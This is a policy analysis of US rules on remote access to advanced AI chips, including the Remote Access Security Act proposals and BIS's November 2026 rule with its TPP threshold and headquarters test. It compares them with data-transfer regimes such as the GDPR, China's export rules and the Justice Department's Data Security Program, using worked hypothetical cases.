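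BIS has meanwhile extended controls to some remote access without new legislation. According to Baker McKenzie, it warned in 2025 that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could already require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in a D:5 country. In November 2026 it issued the remote access rule, which covers data centres abroad but not those in the United States. Rogelberg reports an estimate that US data centres supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. Either version of RASA would let BIS regulate these data centres.

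Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a smaller measure, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. According to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the law now generally prohibits providers from giving the government customers' records or the content of their accounts, so a provider that reports suspected misuse takes a legal risk.

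The act would not change who may rent a chip. Moolenaar said in the same announcement that it would require providers to verify their users' identities, but the announcement describes only voluntary reporting. Providers also have little commercial reason to report a customer who pays for thousands of chips. The act would be more useful alongside an access rule, because a provider that risks a penalty for serving the wrong customer has a reason to report early. Moolenaar also supports access rules, and welcomed BIS's November rule as "an important step" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

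### Finer control than a border allows

There is also a practical case for access-based rules. In December 2023, when BIS was asking the public how to deal with IaaS, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compared what a government can control after a company exports a chip with what it can control while a company rents one out.

| | Exported chip | Rented chip |
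|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only | Provider can refuse customers by location or jurisdiction |
| User | First buyer only | Provider can check each customer repeatedly |
| Use | No control | Provider sees how much computing a customer uses, which hints at the project's scale |
| Later changes | No control | Provider can reduce or stop the service at any time |

Control over quantity may be the most valuable of these. Heim and Egan observe that a few advanced chips would give a Chinese company little it could not get at home. But a government that allows small sales cannot stop buyers from combining the chips into a large cluster later. A provider, by contrast, can let a customer use ten chips and refuse a request for a thousand more.

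Heim and Egan advised BIS to concentrate on customers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a threshold from an executive order that President Biden had signed that October. US providers would have to refuse companies above that threshold if they were on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would take business from American providers, send customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to build up its own capacity.

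The threshold was high. At 16 bits an H100 performs at most 989.5 trillion operations per second, so 2,000 of them would need

10²⁶ ÷ (2,000 × 989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months of uninterrupted work at peak speed. Real training runs often reach only about 40 per cent of the peak, which would stretch the job to some four years. The laboratory in Shanghai could therefore train a substantial model without coming near the limit. Heim and Egan foresaw that customers might stay below the threshold or split their work among providers, and suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures on smaller users every six months.

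Heim and Egan also wrote that the models of 2023 had not yet proved to pose significant national security risks, and that the United States could extend the restrictions to other customers once such risks appeared. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. A government this worried about finished models has less reason to wait before restricting the computing power used to produce them. The comparison still holds, but the narrow policy that Heim and Egan drew from it fits less well now than it did in 2023.

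At about the same time, CSET advised against controlling access for all users in China, partly because BIS had only a poor way to do it. BIS could have extended its controls on US persons, but a foreign provider could then have avoided them by keeping Americans out of its China sales team. RASA would close that particular loophole, because BIS's power would depend on whether the chip was subject to US jurisdiction, not on who sold the service.

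### Does the definition cover too much?

An accountant in São Paulo who uses a spreadsheet program running on a server in Virginia would meet every condition of the House definition except the finding of serious risk, because she is a foreign person using a US item over the internet from another location. Baker McKenzie infers from that condition that BIS would not restrict all cloud services. IAPS warns that too broad a text could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services".

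A supporter can answer that ECRA already gives BIS equally broad authority over exports. BIS could require a licence for almost any American product, yet it lets most ordinary goods go to most countries without one. Americans for Responsible Innovation also stresses that RASA itself imposes no new controls.

This reply is partly right, but cloud companies would lack the decades of practice that have taught exporters which goods BIS cares about. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies have built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export.

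Congress could make RASA's scope more certain by limiting the bill to items on the Commerce Control List, as the Senate version does and IAPS recommends. The bill's 2024 predecessor had the same limit. But the list also covers much besides AI chips, such as the encryption programs in BIS's 2014 opinion. A minimum quantity would help more, because it would exclude a student in Toronto who rents one H100 for an afternoon. Neither version of RASA sets a minimum, but BIS could add one by regulation.

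Foreign employees raise a different problem. Suppose an engineer in the Zurich office of a California company starts a training job on her employer's servers in Oregon. She receives no chip and no controlled technical information, so her access isn't an export under the current rules. Under the House bill, her log-in would count as remote access once the Secretary had made a finding about the chips.

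The Senate bill would not restrict her if she is Swiss, but a colleague in the company's Shanghai office might count as a foreign person of concern. The bill's effect on that colleague would then depend on whether the company's own servers are a "cloud infrastructure service". They may be, since NIST's definition of cloud computing includes private clouds that serve a single organisation.

The sensible solution is to treat the organisation that directs the computing as the user, and its employees as part of it. A headquarters test does this, and it would let both engineers keep working. But both bills define the user as a "person", without distinguishing people who act for themselves from people who act for an employer. BIS would have to write that distinction into its regulations, and its deemed export rules take the opposite approach because they go by an individual's nationality.

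The hardest case is someone who uses a finished model. A person in Shanghai who types a question into an American chatbot causes controlled chips to run, but cannot choose the software or train a model. The Senate text excludes this kind of use because it covers only IaaS. IAPS reads the House text as also covering SaaS, which would in effect give BIS authority over access to American AI models.

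IAPS sees some merit in defining scope by who can use the chips. The Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under rules about military intelligence, and it was unclear whether those rules covered people who used the models online without receiving a copy. Anthropic shut off access to the models, and IAPS infers that the company read the restriction as covering online use. IAPS argues that Congress could use RASA to define what BIS may and may not do about online access to models, so that the executive branch doesn't have to stretch rules that fit badly.

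The argument from consistency, that people should not rent what they may not buy, does not settle whether controls should also cover finished models. If the harm lies in the computing, then a finished model that helps someone attack a power grid causes harm too, and the attacker needs far less computing than the developers did. An access-based rule for chips can still exclude finished models on the ground that their users cannot direct the chips to do whatever they like. But that depends on a judgement about how much control a user must have before the rule applies, which does not follow from the consistency principle.

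### The laboratory in Shanghai, by user

If the Secretary has made the necessary finding about H100s and BIS has issued regulations requiring a licence for Chinese customers, both versions of RASA produce the same result in the three cases.

In (a), the laboratory is a foreign person with its headquarters in China. It uses US-designed chips in Malaysia over a network from Shanghai, so the rental needs a licence. The owner's Singaporean nationality does not affect whether the definition applies, though it may greatly affect enforcement.

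In (b), the rental needs a licence for the same reasons. A purely location-based test does not cover it because the chips never leave Virginia. But the Senate version would not apply if the laboratory flew its engineers to Seattle and they ran the training job from there, because they would no longer be connecting from outside the United States.

In (c), the subsidiary in Singapore is a foreign person under the House bill wherever its parent is. Under the Senate bill, it is a foreign person of concern because its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai. The parent company's engineers also count in their own right when they use the chips. The law is clear, but BIS and the provider have to find out who owns the subsidiary and who is using its account, which they can't learn from shipping records.

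The laboratory could also pay an American company to train the model for it. The company's staff would run the job in Virginia, and no foreign person would use the chips. Neither version of RASA would apply to the training, and BIS would instead have to decide whether sending the finished model to Shanghai was an export.

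## The combined approach: the US remote access rule of November 2026

The remote access rule requires a licence when chips go to a data centre, or when the data centre puts them to a new use, if the data centre will supply restricted companies with a large amount of computing power. BIS still regulates what happens to the chips, as in location-based rules, and does not regulate logging in. But whether a licence is required now depends on who will use the computing power and how much they will get, as in access-based rules.

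News reports have misread this combination in opposite ways. The rule covers data centres in any foreign country when their customers come from arms-embargoed countries, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, put the data centres themselves in the embargoed countries. BIS did not treat remote access itself as the export, which would have contradicted its 2009 opinion, but AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described it that way.

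### The warning of May 2025

BIS had already tried the combination in a May 2025 policy statement on training AI models. The statement relied on older "catch-all" controls, which apply to nearly any product if the exporter knows that it will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by the military intelligence services of certain countries. BIS warned that these controls could apply to someone who ships advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau and that the model will be used in one of those ways. They could also apply to a provider that already has the chips and starts using them for such training, because a change in end use counts as an in-country transfer. A US person who supports the training could also need a licence, even without handling any chips.

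A provider therefore had to worry only if it knew what the model was for, and few customers would tell it. A laboratory in Shanghai might train a general-purpose model with no military customer in mind, and an intelligence agency might adopt it a year later. A provider that rented thousands of chips to the laboratory could truthfully say it knew of no weapons work.

In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the headquarters test but replaced the test of a model's purpose with a threshold for the quantity of computing. BIS reasons that companies can use computing power above the threshold to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as cyber-espionage or weapons design. Treating quantity as the sign of danger makes the rule much easier to apply, but it also means that a Chinese drug company needs a licence to simulate proteins on 1,000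 rented H100s. The catch-all controls still apply below the threshold.

### What the exporter has to know

The new control, in § 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that chip makers buy separately (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the covered items needs a licence if, at the time of the transaction, they have "knowledge" that the items are for a data centre that will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP.

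Under the EAR, people have knowledge of a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. BIS can infer this awareness if they deliberately avoid finding out. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 200 servers to a data centre in Malaysia, and the trade press has reported that the data centre signed a five-year contract with a Chinese internet company. The manufacturer cannot protect itself by avoiding questions about the contract. If it asks and gets a false but convincing answer, it probably lacks knowledge, and the responsibility lies with whoever lied.

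BIS expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. The day after BIS released the rule, Morales reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026) that Nvidia was telling customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. The warning also helps Nvidia, because customers who received it will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

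### Whose computing counts

The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. It therefore covers the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not the Shanghai office of a Dutch company or a Chinese engineer who works for a bank in Frankfurt. BIS has used the same test for chip purchases since 2023, so the same definition of a restricted company now applies to buying chips and renting access to them.

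A company's owners and its headquarters can be in different countries. If Chinese investors hold 40 per cent of a company that its managers run from Singapore, the due diligence BIS expects should reveal the investors, but the headquarters may still be in Singapore. The Chinese stake is a warning sign, so the provider must decide whether the head office is really there.

The control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" a restricted company. The word "indirect" lets BIS reach a reseller in Bangkok that rents data-centre capacity and passes it on to a customer in Shenzhen. The word "for" appears to cover a provider that trains a model itself and delivers the result to a Chinese client, which neither version of RASA would restrict. BIS also describes the control in terms of computing power, without limiting it to IaaS, so a provider probably cannot escape it by adding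 a layer of its own software, although it could under the Senate bill.

### Twelve million units of TPP

The threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is much faster. The company sells it in several forms, including the GB200, a module that combines two AI processors with a general-purpose one. According to Nvidia's specifications, each of the two AI processors performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, once the sparsity shortcut is left out. That is 2,500 MacTOPS, and the formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 chip rule gives

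TPP = 2 × 2,500 × 8 = 40,000

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300.

| | H100 | One AI processor in a GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 40,000 |
| Largest number within the threshold | 757 | 300 |
| Equivalent in Nvidia's usual units | 94 servers of 8 | 4 racks of 72 |

Three hundred processors make up 150 GB200 modules, so companies need to be clear about which they are counting. Nvidia's customers often buy these processors in racks of 72. Four racks have an aggregate TPP of 11,520,000, which is within the threshold, but a fifth exceeds it by bringing the total to 14,400,000.

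A company can still do serious work with less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. On 757 such chips the job would take

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months. The threshold would thus not have stopped a patient company from training one of the best open models of 2024. It does stop a company from renting the far larger clusters that leading developers were using by 2026, at least in one place.

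Because TPP is a rate, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 750 H100s for three years stays below it, but one who rents 2,000 for a weekend exceeds it, despite doing a small fraction of the computing. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Heim and Egan proposed in 2023 would have had the opposite effect, since it counted the total computing that went into a model. BIS could hardly have used a total in this rule, because an exporter knows how many chips are in a shipment but not how long each tenant will run them.

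Customers could respond by splitting their rentals across data centres. To make this harder, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Two halls that a cloud company runs as one system therefore count together, but data centres run by unrelated companies in Johor and Osaka presumably do not, even if the same customer rents 700 H100s from each. Training one model across both sites would be slow and awkward, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model across them would be much easier, because each copy can answer requests on its own.

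It is less clear whether BIS counts customers separately or together. One passage of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and another refers to computing power for "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, the total is over the threshold but no single firm comes close. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. The law firm also names the threshold and how BIS aggregates computing power as key subjects for public comment.

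### When a data centre changes its customers

BIS also requires a licence when a data centre begins to supply restricted companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived. Otherwise, a data centre could easily avoid the rule by listing Malaysian customers when the chips are shipped and signing up Chinese ones a month later. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, has to apply, even if they had no part in the original export.

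BIS can treat this as an in-country transfer without claiming that every tenant is an end user of the chips. The data centre remains the end user, but its use of the chips changes from serving unrestricted customers to serving restricted ones. This approach takes BIS further into regulating chip rental than any of its earlier rules.

BIS also restricts the "de minimis" exemption, under which the EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if its controlled US content is below a certain share of its value, usually 25 per cent. According to Morrison Foerster, companies cannot rely on this exemption under § 744.24 if they know that the chips are for the prohibited use. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the control by building US chips into a larger foreign-made system. The exemption would rarely have covered an ordinary AI server, since the chips account for most of its price, but it might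 have covered a whole data hall sold as a single product.

Many AI chips are made outside the United States. BIS applies its controls to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

The hardest cases are data centres that were already serving restricted companies when BIS published the rule on 19 November. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. But their chips have already arrived and their use of them has not changed, so there is no obvious export or transfer for BIS to license. BIS therefore warns that operators who carry on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat is likely to matter more to companies that plan to buy new chips every year or two than to those that intend to run their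 existing machines until they wear out.

The deadline has already affected business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The figure probably overstates the lasting loss, because it includes contracts that are only waiting for a licence. SemiAnalysis also thinks that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them abroad. They could stay below the threshold by spreading the work over many small sites, but the BIS rule covers running models as well as training them, so a large site would still need a licence.

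Under certain conditions, chips that were already on their way to a buyer on 19 November can complete the journey under the old rules until 21 December.

### Recommender systems and the review of licences

The exception for commercial recommender systems is the only part of the rule that depends on what the computing power is used for. BIS considers that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exception, many Chinese-owned shopping and social media companies would have needed a licence to keep serving their customers outside China.

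Like the May 2025 statement, the exception requires the provider to know what its customer is computing, which is difficult. A provider that rents raw computing power to an online retailer will usually have to rely on the retailer's word, backed by a contract. For a company that does both exempt and non-exempt work, being over the threshold may also depend on whether BIS counts the exempt work. A retailer that uses 2,000 H100s for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot is over the threshold in total but well under it for the chatbot alone.

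Other restricted customers may still get a licence. BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. Companies that want to buy the chips often face a stricter standard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, generally kept the presumption of denial for exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies were located, although it relaxed the policy for certain less powerful chips going to China. Under the new rule, buyers and renters therefore face the same headquarters test but may not have the same chance of a licence.

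The difference is defensible because a rental is easier to reverse than a sale, but case-by-case review gives BIS wide discretion. It could approve most applications and change little, or approve almost none, without amending the rule.

### Licences for five countries

The second, location-based part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

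The exemption for US-headquartered companies also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States, and the chip supplier has to report on the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to the second part of the rule, so an American cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of that capacity to a Chinese customer.

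| Location and owner of the data centre | No restricted customers | Restricted customers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singaporean owner | Licence, because of the country | Licence, for both reasons |
| Malaysia, American owner | No licence, but monthly reports | Licence, because of the customers |
| Japan, Japanese owner | No licence | Licence, because of the customers |

The two requirements address different risks. Under the country requirement, BIS examines a shipment to Malaysia before the chips leave, which helps against smuggling but would be unnecessary if BIS trusted the recipient to keep the chips. The customer requirement also applies in Japan, where diversion is a smaller concern but Tencent has reportedly rented thousands of Blackwell chips.

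BIS also partly closed a third route, in which a company designs its own chip and has it made by a factory in another country. Under an earlier rule, factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres, which need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

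Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. The repeal also removed the rule's control on model weights. BIS has restored its earlier list of destinations and added the five countries. Exporting to France therefore does not in itself require a licence, but the exporter still has to find out whether the French data centre has large Chinese tenants.

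### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Many operators bought their chips believing they could rent them to any customer US sanctions did not bar them from serving. In the rule's text, BIS takes a position on whether earlier data centres with restricted customers complied with the law. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

The strict view has some support in the older rules. BIS already required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that this requirement still applied even though the Bureau was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. If someone builds a data hall to a Chinese company's specifications and that company reserves every chip in it for five years, the chips were arguably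 for that company from the start.

But BIS had told cloud providers since 2009 that the EAR did not cover supplying computing power. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that before November 2026 the controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where the chips could not be sent without a licence. BIS also calls its own restrictions "new", and a 90-day grace period makes little sense for conduct that was already illegal. The strict view is therefore most plausible for a data centre equipped for one Chinese tenant, and least plausible for a general cloud service that acquired Chinese customers later.

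The answer also matters to people other than the original exporters. The EAR forbid anyone to use, store, finance or service an item if they know that someone exported it illegally. If the early shipments broke the law, a bank that knowingly lends against the chips or an engineer who knowingly repairs them could also be violating the EAR. The May 2026 guidance stated that it did not require "bona fide" operators to stop using or servicing their chips if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. That protection lasts only "until further notice" and does not cover an operator whose activities BIS decides were inconsistent with the EAR.

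### Authority and authorship

BIS issued the rule without waiting for RASA. Most of the rule has a fairly secure legal basis under ECRA because it regulates shipments and changes of use instead of rentals. The requirement for existing services has the weakest basis because it applies without a new shipment or change of use.

Opponents may struggle to test these questions in court. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual statutory duty to consult the public before issuing a rule, and from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies use to challenge most federal regulations. A company could still argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, but such claims rarely succeed. It is more practical to persuade BIS to amend the rule. The agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need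 licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also took the unusual step of stating in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for foreign and defence policy, had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the rule as the Commerce Department's work and suggested that it could help the department answer its critics.

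Who wrote the rule probably has little legal effect, because BIS issued it in its own name and under its own powers. It may matter more in daily use. Companies that want to know whether BIS adds up the computing power of unrelated customers have to ask BIS officials, who by the agency's account did not write the text. Those officials will also decide on licences, so the effect of a rule that other parts of the government wanted depends on how strictly BIS applies it.

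The rule's content makes Treasury's role less strange. The department runs US financial sanctions, which apply to people and companies wherever they are, so it has long experience with the kind of ownership questions that chip exporters must now ask. Neither department has publicly explained why Treasury took the lead.

### The laboratory in Shanghai, under the combined rule

The laboratory's 2,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 31,664,000, more than two and a half times the threshold.

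In (a), the Singaporean owner needs a licence to bring new chips into Malaysia, whoever its customers are. If it knows that the laboratory will be one of them, BIS will also review the application under § 744.24. If the chips are already in Malaysia and have served only local companies, the owner needs a licence before it rents them to the laboratory, because that would change how it uses them. If the laboratory was already using all 2,000 chips before 19 November, the owner has until 17 February. If the laboratory can manage with 700, and no other restricted customers or linked sites bring the total over the threshold, the owner can rent them out without a licence under § 744.24.

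The new control does not apply in (b). It requires an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and chips that stay in Virginia undergo none of these, even though BIS describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located". A provider in Virginia therefore needs no permission under the new control to rent chips to the laboratory, whereas the laboratory's provider in Malaysia does. Only older restrictions apply, such as the one on US persons who knowingly support the training of models for military intelligence.

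In (c), the Singaporean subsidiary counts as a restricted company because its parent is headquartered in Shanghai. The result is the same as in (a) if the data centre is in Malaysia and the same as in (b) if it is in Virginia. If the subsidiary hid its link to its parent and the data centre made proper enquiries but found nothing, the data centre would lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. The laboratory would then get its computing power until someone discovered the connection.

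The laboratory might also pay an American company to train the model for it. If the company used its own data centre in Malaysia, it would be supplying computing power "for" a restricted customer and would probably need a licence, even if nobody in Shanghai logged in. It would not need a licence under § 744.24 to do the same work in Virginia.

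## How rules on datasets and model weights define a transfer

A developer who rents chips needs a dataset to train on and ends up with a trained model. Both are files that people can copy or open from another country without shipping anything. Most data regulators have decided that opening a file from abroad counts as exporting it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of questions and answers, treats giving someone remote access to an encrypted file of controlled technical information as equivalent to sending it. But under the same guidance, letting foreigners use controlled equipment does not in itself require a licence unless they learn controlled technical information by doing so.

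### Opening a file from another country

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, but does not define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data regulators, supplied a definition in *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). It relies on the GDPR's distinction between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. A transfer takes place if three conditions hold:

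- a controller or processor, the "exporter", is subject to the GDPR for the activity in question;
- the exporter sends the data to another controller or processor, the "importer", or otherwise makes the data available to it;
- the importer is in a country outside the area, or is an international organisation.

An exporter can make data available without sending it. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish their analyses, the EDPB's examples include creating an account, accepting a request for remote access and giving out the password to a file. If a support company in India logs in to a German hospital's server, that is therefore a transfer, even if the company never downloads a record.

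However, the importer has to be a separate organisation. In an EDPB example, an employee of a Polish company travels abroad and opens the company's databases from his laptop. This is not a transfer, because the employee is part of the company. Two companies in the same group count as separate, so a German parent that lets its Shanghai subsidiary read customer records may be making a transfer.

Under EU law, exporters of personal data need a legal basis for a transfer, such as an EU decision that the destination protects personal data adequately, or a standard contract with the importer. The EU has made no such decision about China. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. The remote access counted as a transfer,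 so the regulator did not need to show that TikTok kept the data on Chinese servers.

China applies much the same idea to data leaving its territory. In its 2022 guide for companies that need a security assessment, the Cyberspace Administration of China describes two main kinds of export. In the first, a company sends abroad data that it collected or generated in China. In the second, the data stay on a server in China, but foreign organisations or individuals can query, retrieve, download or export them. Read literally, the second kind includes giving a foreign user an account with access to the data, even if nobody has used it yet.

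Anyone exporting data from China must pass a government assessment, sign a standard contract or obtain a certificate, depending on the amount and sensitivity of the data. Rules issued in March 2024 exempt many smaller exports, including ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year. Exports of "important data", whose leak could harm national security or the economy, always need an assessment. These rules are separate from the export controls on AI technologies that China drafted in 2026.

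### Restricting access without a transfer

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program goes further towards defining a transfer by who gets access. The department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) created the program, which took effect that April. It prohibits or restricts dealings in which a US person gives a "country of concern" or a "covered person" access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, CU Anschutz's guide for its university researchers, lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

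The program defines access as "logical or physical access", including the ability to read, copy, decrypt or edit the data on a cloud platform or any other system. The definition does not mention the server's location, so the program treats a file stored in Ohio the same way as a copy stored in Frankfurt.

Covered persons include foreign companies that are organised or have their principal place of business in a country of concern, and foreign companies in which such countries or other covered persons own at least 50 per cent. Foreign individuals are covered if they work for one of these companies or for the government of a country of concern, or if they live mainly in such a country. Because the test for individuals depends on employer and residence rather than nationality, a German citizen who lives in Shanghai is covered, even on a trip to Singapore, while a Chinese citizen who lives in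 Berlin and works for a German bank is not.

The ownership test would be simpler than a headquarters test for the company described earlier, which is run from Singapore and 40 per cent owned by Chinese investors. Their share is below the threshold, so nobody has to work out where the company's head office really is. But investors can avoid a fixed threshold by keeping their stake just under it, which may be why the Attorney General can also designate people and companies individually.

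The program applies above a threshold that varies with the data's sensitivity: 100 Americans for genomic data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The Department adds up all the data that passes between the same US person and the same foreign person over 12 months. BIS's remote access rule, by contrast, left unclear whether ten unrelated customers would count together.

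Even this rule applies only to certain commercial transactions. It covers data brokerage, which means selling or licensing data, as well as agreements with vendors, employees and investors. If an American researcher shares genomic data with a co-author in China and no money or other benefit changes hands, the Department does not treat the exchange as data brokerage, even though the co-author gets the same access as a paying customer would.

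The Department could regulate access directly because it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Under that act, a President who has declared an emergency can restrict transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. ECRA, the basis for BIS's chip rules, mainly covers exports of items. The two agencies' different definitions therefore reflect their legal powers as well as their views of the risk.

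### Why the keys matter more than the server

Under the 2016 encryption provision mentioned earlier, a company that sends controlled technology or software across a border, or stores it abroad, is not exporting it if it meets four conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. The file must be unclassified, and the company must protect it with end-to-end encryption. The encryption must follow a US federal standard or be at least as effective. The company also must not intentionally store the file in a D:5 country, though a file that only passes through one on the internet does not count as stored there.

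With end-to-end encryption, a file stays unreadable from when it leaves the sender, or the sender's network in one country, until it reaches the recipient, or the recipient's network in another. No third party may receive the means to decrypt it. The sender and recipient can be the same company, so a company can rent foreign storage for its own backups. The company may decrypt files inside its network to scan them for malware, but under BIS's 2016 guidance it cannot treat offices in several countries as one network.

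A chip designer in Texas can thus keep its designs on a rented server in Frankfurt without exporting them. If the designer gives the storage provider a key, the provider can read the designs and the exemption no longer applies, even though the file and the server have not changed. The server's location is therefore a poor guide to who can read the file.

BIS therefore regulates "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* requires the same kind of authorisation for handing over this information as for handing over the technology itself, if the person who provides it knows that someone will use it to obtain the technology without authorisation. Under the 2016 guidance, no export takes place when an American employee in Britain opens a suitably encrypted file on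 a US server, but if a British colleague opens it, the company needs whatever authorisation it would need to send the file to Britain.

The ban on storage in D:5 countries is left over from the location-based approach. A plausible reason is that a government can keep an encrypted file until someone leaks the key or code-breaking improves. The State Department's rule for military technology is stricter. It also withholds the exemption when someone intentionally sends the encrypted file to a person in a country it proscribes, as another comparison on JD Supra shows.

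European regulators and the Justice Department treat encryption as a safeguard that doesn't exempt data from their rules. Under the GDPR, sending an encrypted medical record to a foreign company for storage is still a transfer, though keeping the keys in Europe can help make it lawful. The Justice Department counts encrypted records towards its thresholds and disregards security measures when deciding whether a transaction involves access. Otherwise, a company could exempt itself from the department's program by judging its own encryption good enough.

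### A dataset in Frankfurt and an engineer in Shanghai

Suppose an American AI company keeps an encrypted training dataset on a server at its Frankfurt branch. The dataset contains the health records of 20,000 Americans and 20,000 Germans, and unpublished instructions for making advanced chips. Sending those instructions to China would require a licence. This mixture is unlikely, but it was chosen to involve all the rules. One of the company's employees, a Chinese citizen who lives in Shanghai, has a key and can open the files over the internet.

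| Rules | Files they cover here | Result | Change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | Chip-making instructions | Company needs the same authorisation as for sending them to China | The engineer is a US citizen and stores no copy in China |
| Data Security Program | American health records | Restricted, and unlawful while she holds a usable key | The records cover fewer than 10,000 Americans |
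| GDPR | All the health records | No transfer | She works for a separate subsidiary in Shanghai |
| China's data export rules | None | No export from China | She adds records collected in China and sends them to Frankfurt |

Under the EAR, moving the encrypted dataset from the United States to Frankfurt is not an export. The company needs a licence when it gives the engineer the key, because it knows that she will read the chip-making instructions. The health records do not affect the licence requirement, since they are not information for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Most training data fall outside the EAR for the same reason, or because they are already published.

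The Data Security Program restricts the engineer's employment because it gives a covered person access to bulk health data. The company could employ her only if it met security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These requirements are meant to deny covered persons access to readable data, so a company that relies on encryption cannot also give her the key. Giving her the key would break the rule even if she never opened a file. If the dataset contained the genomes of 150 Americans, the Department would prohibit her employment outright.

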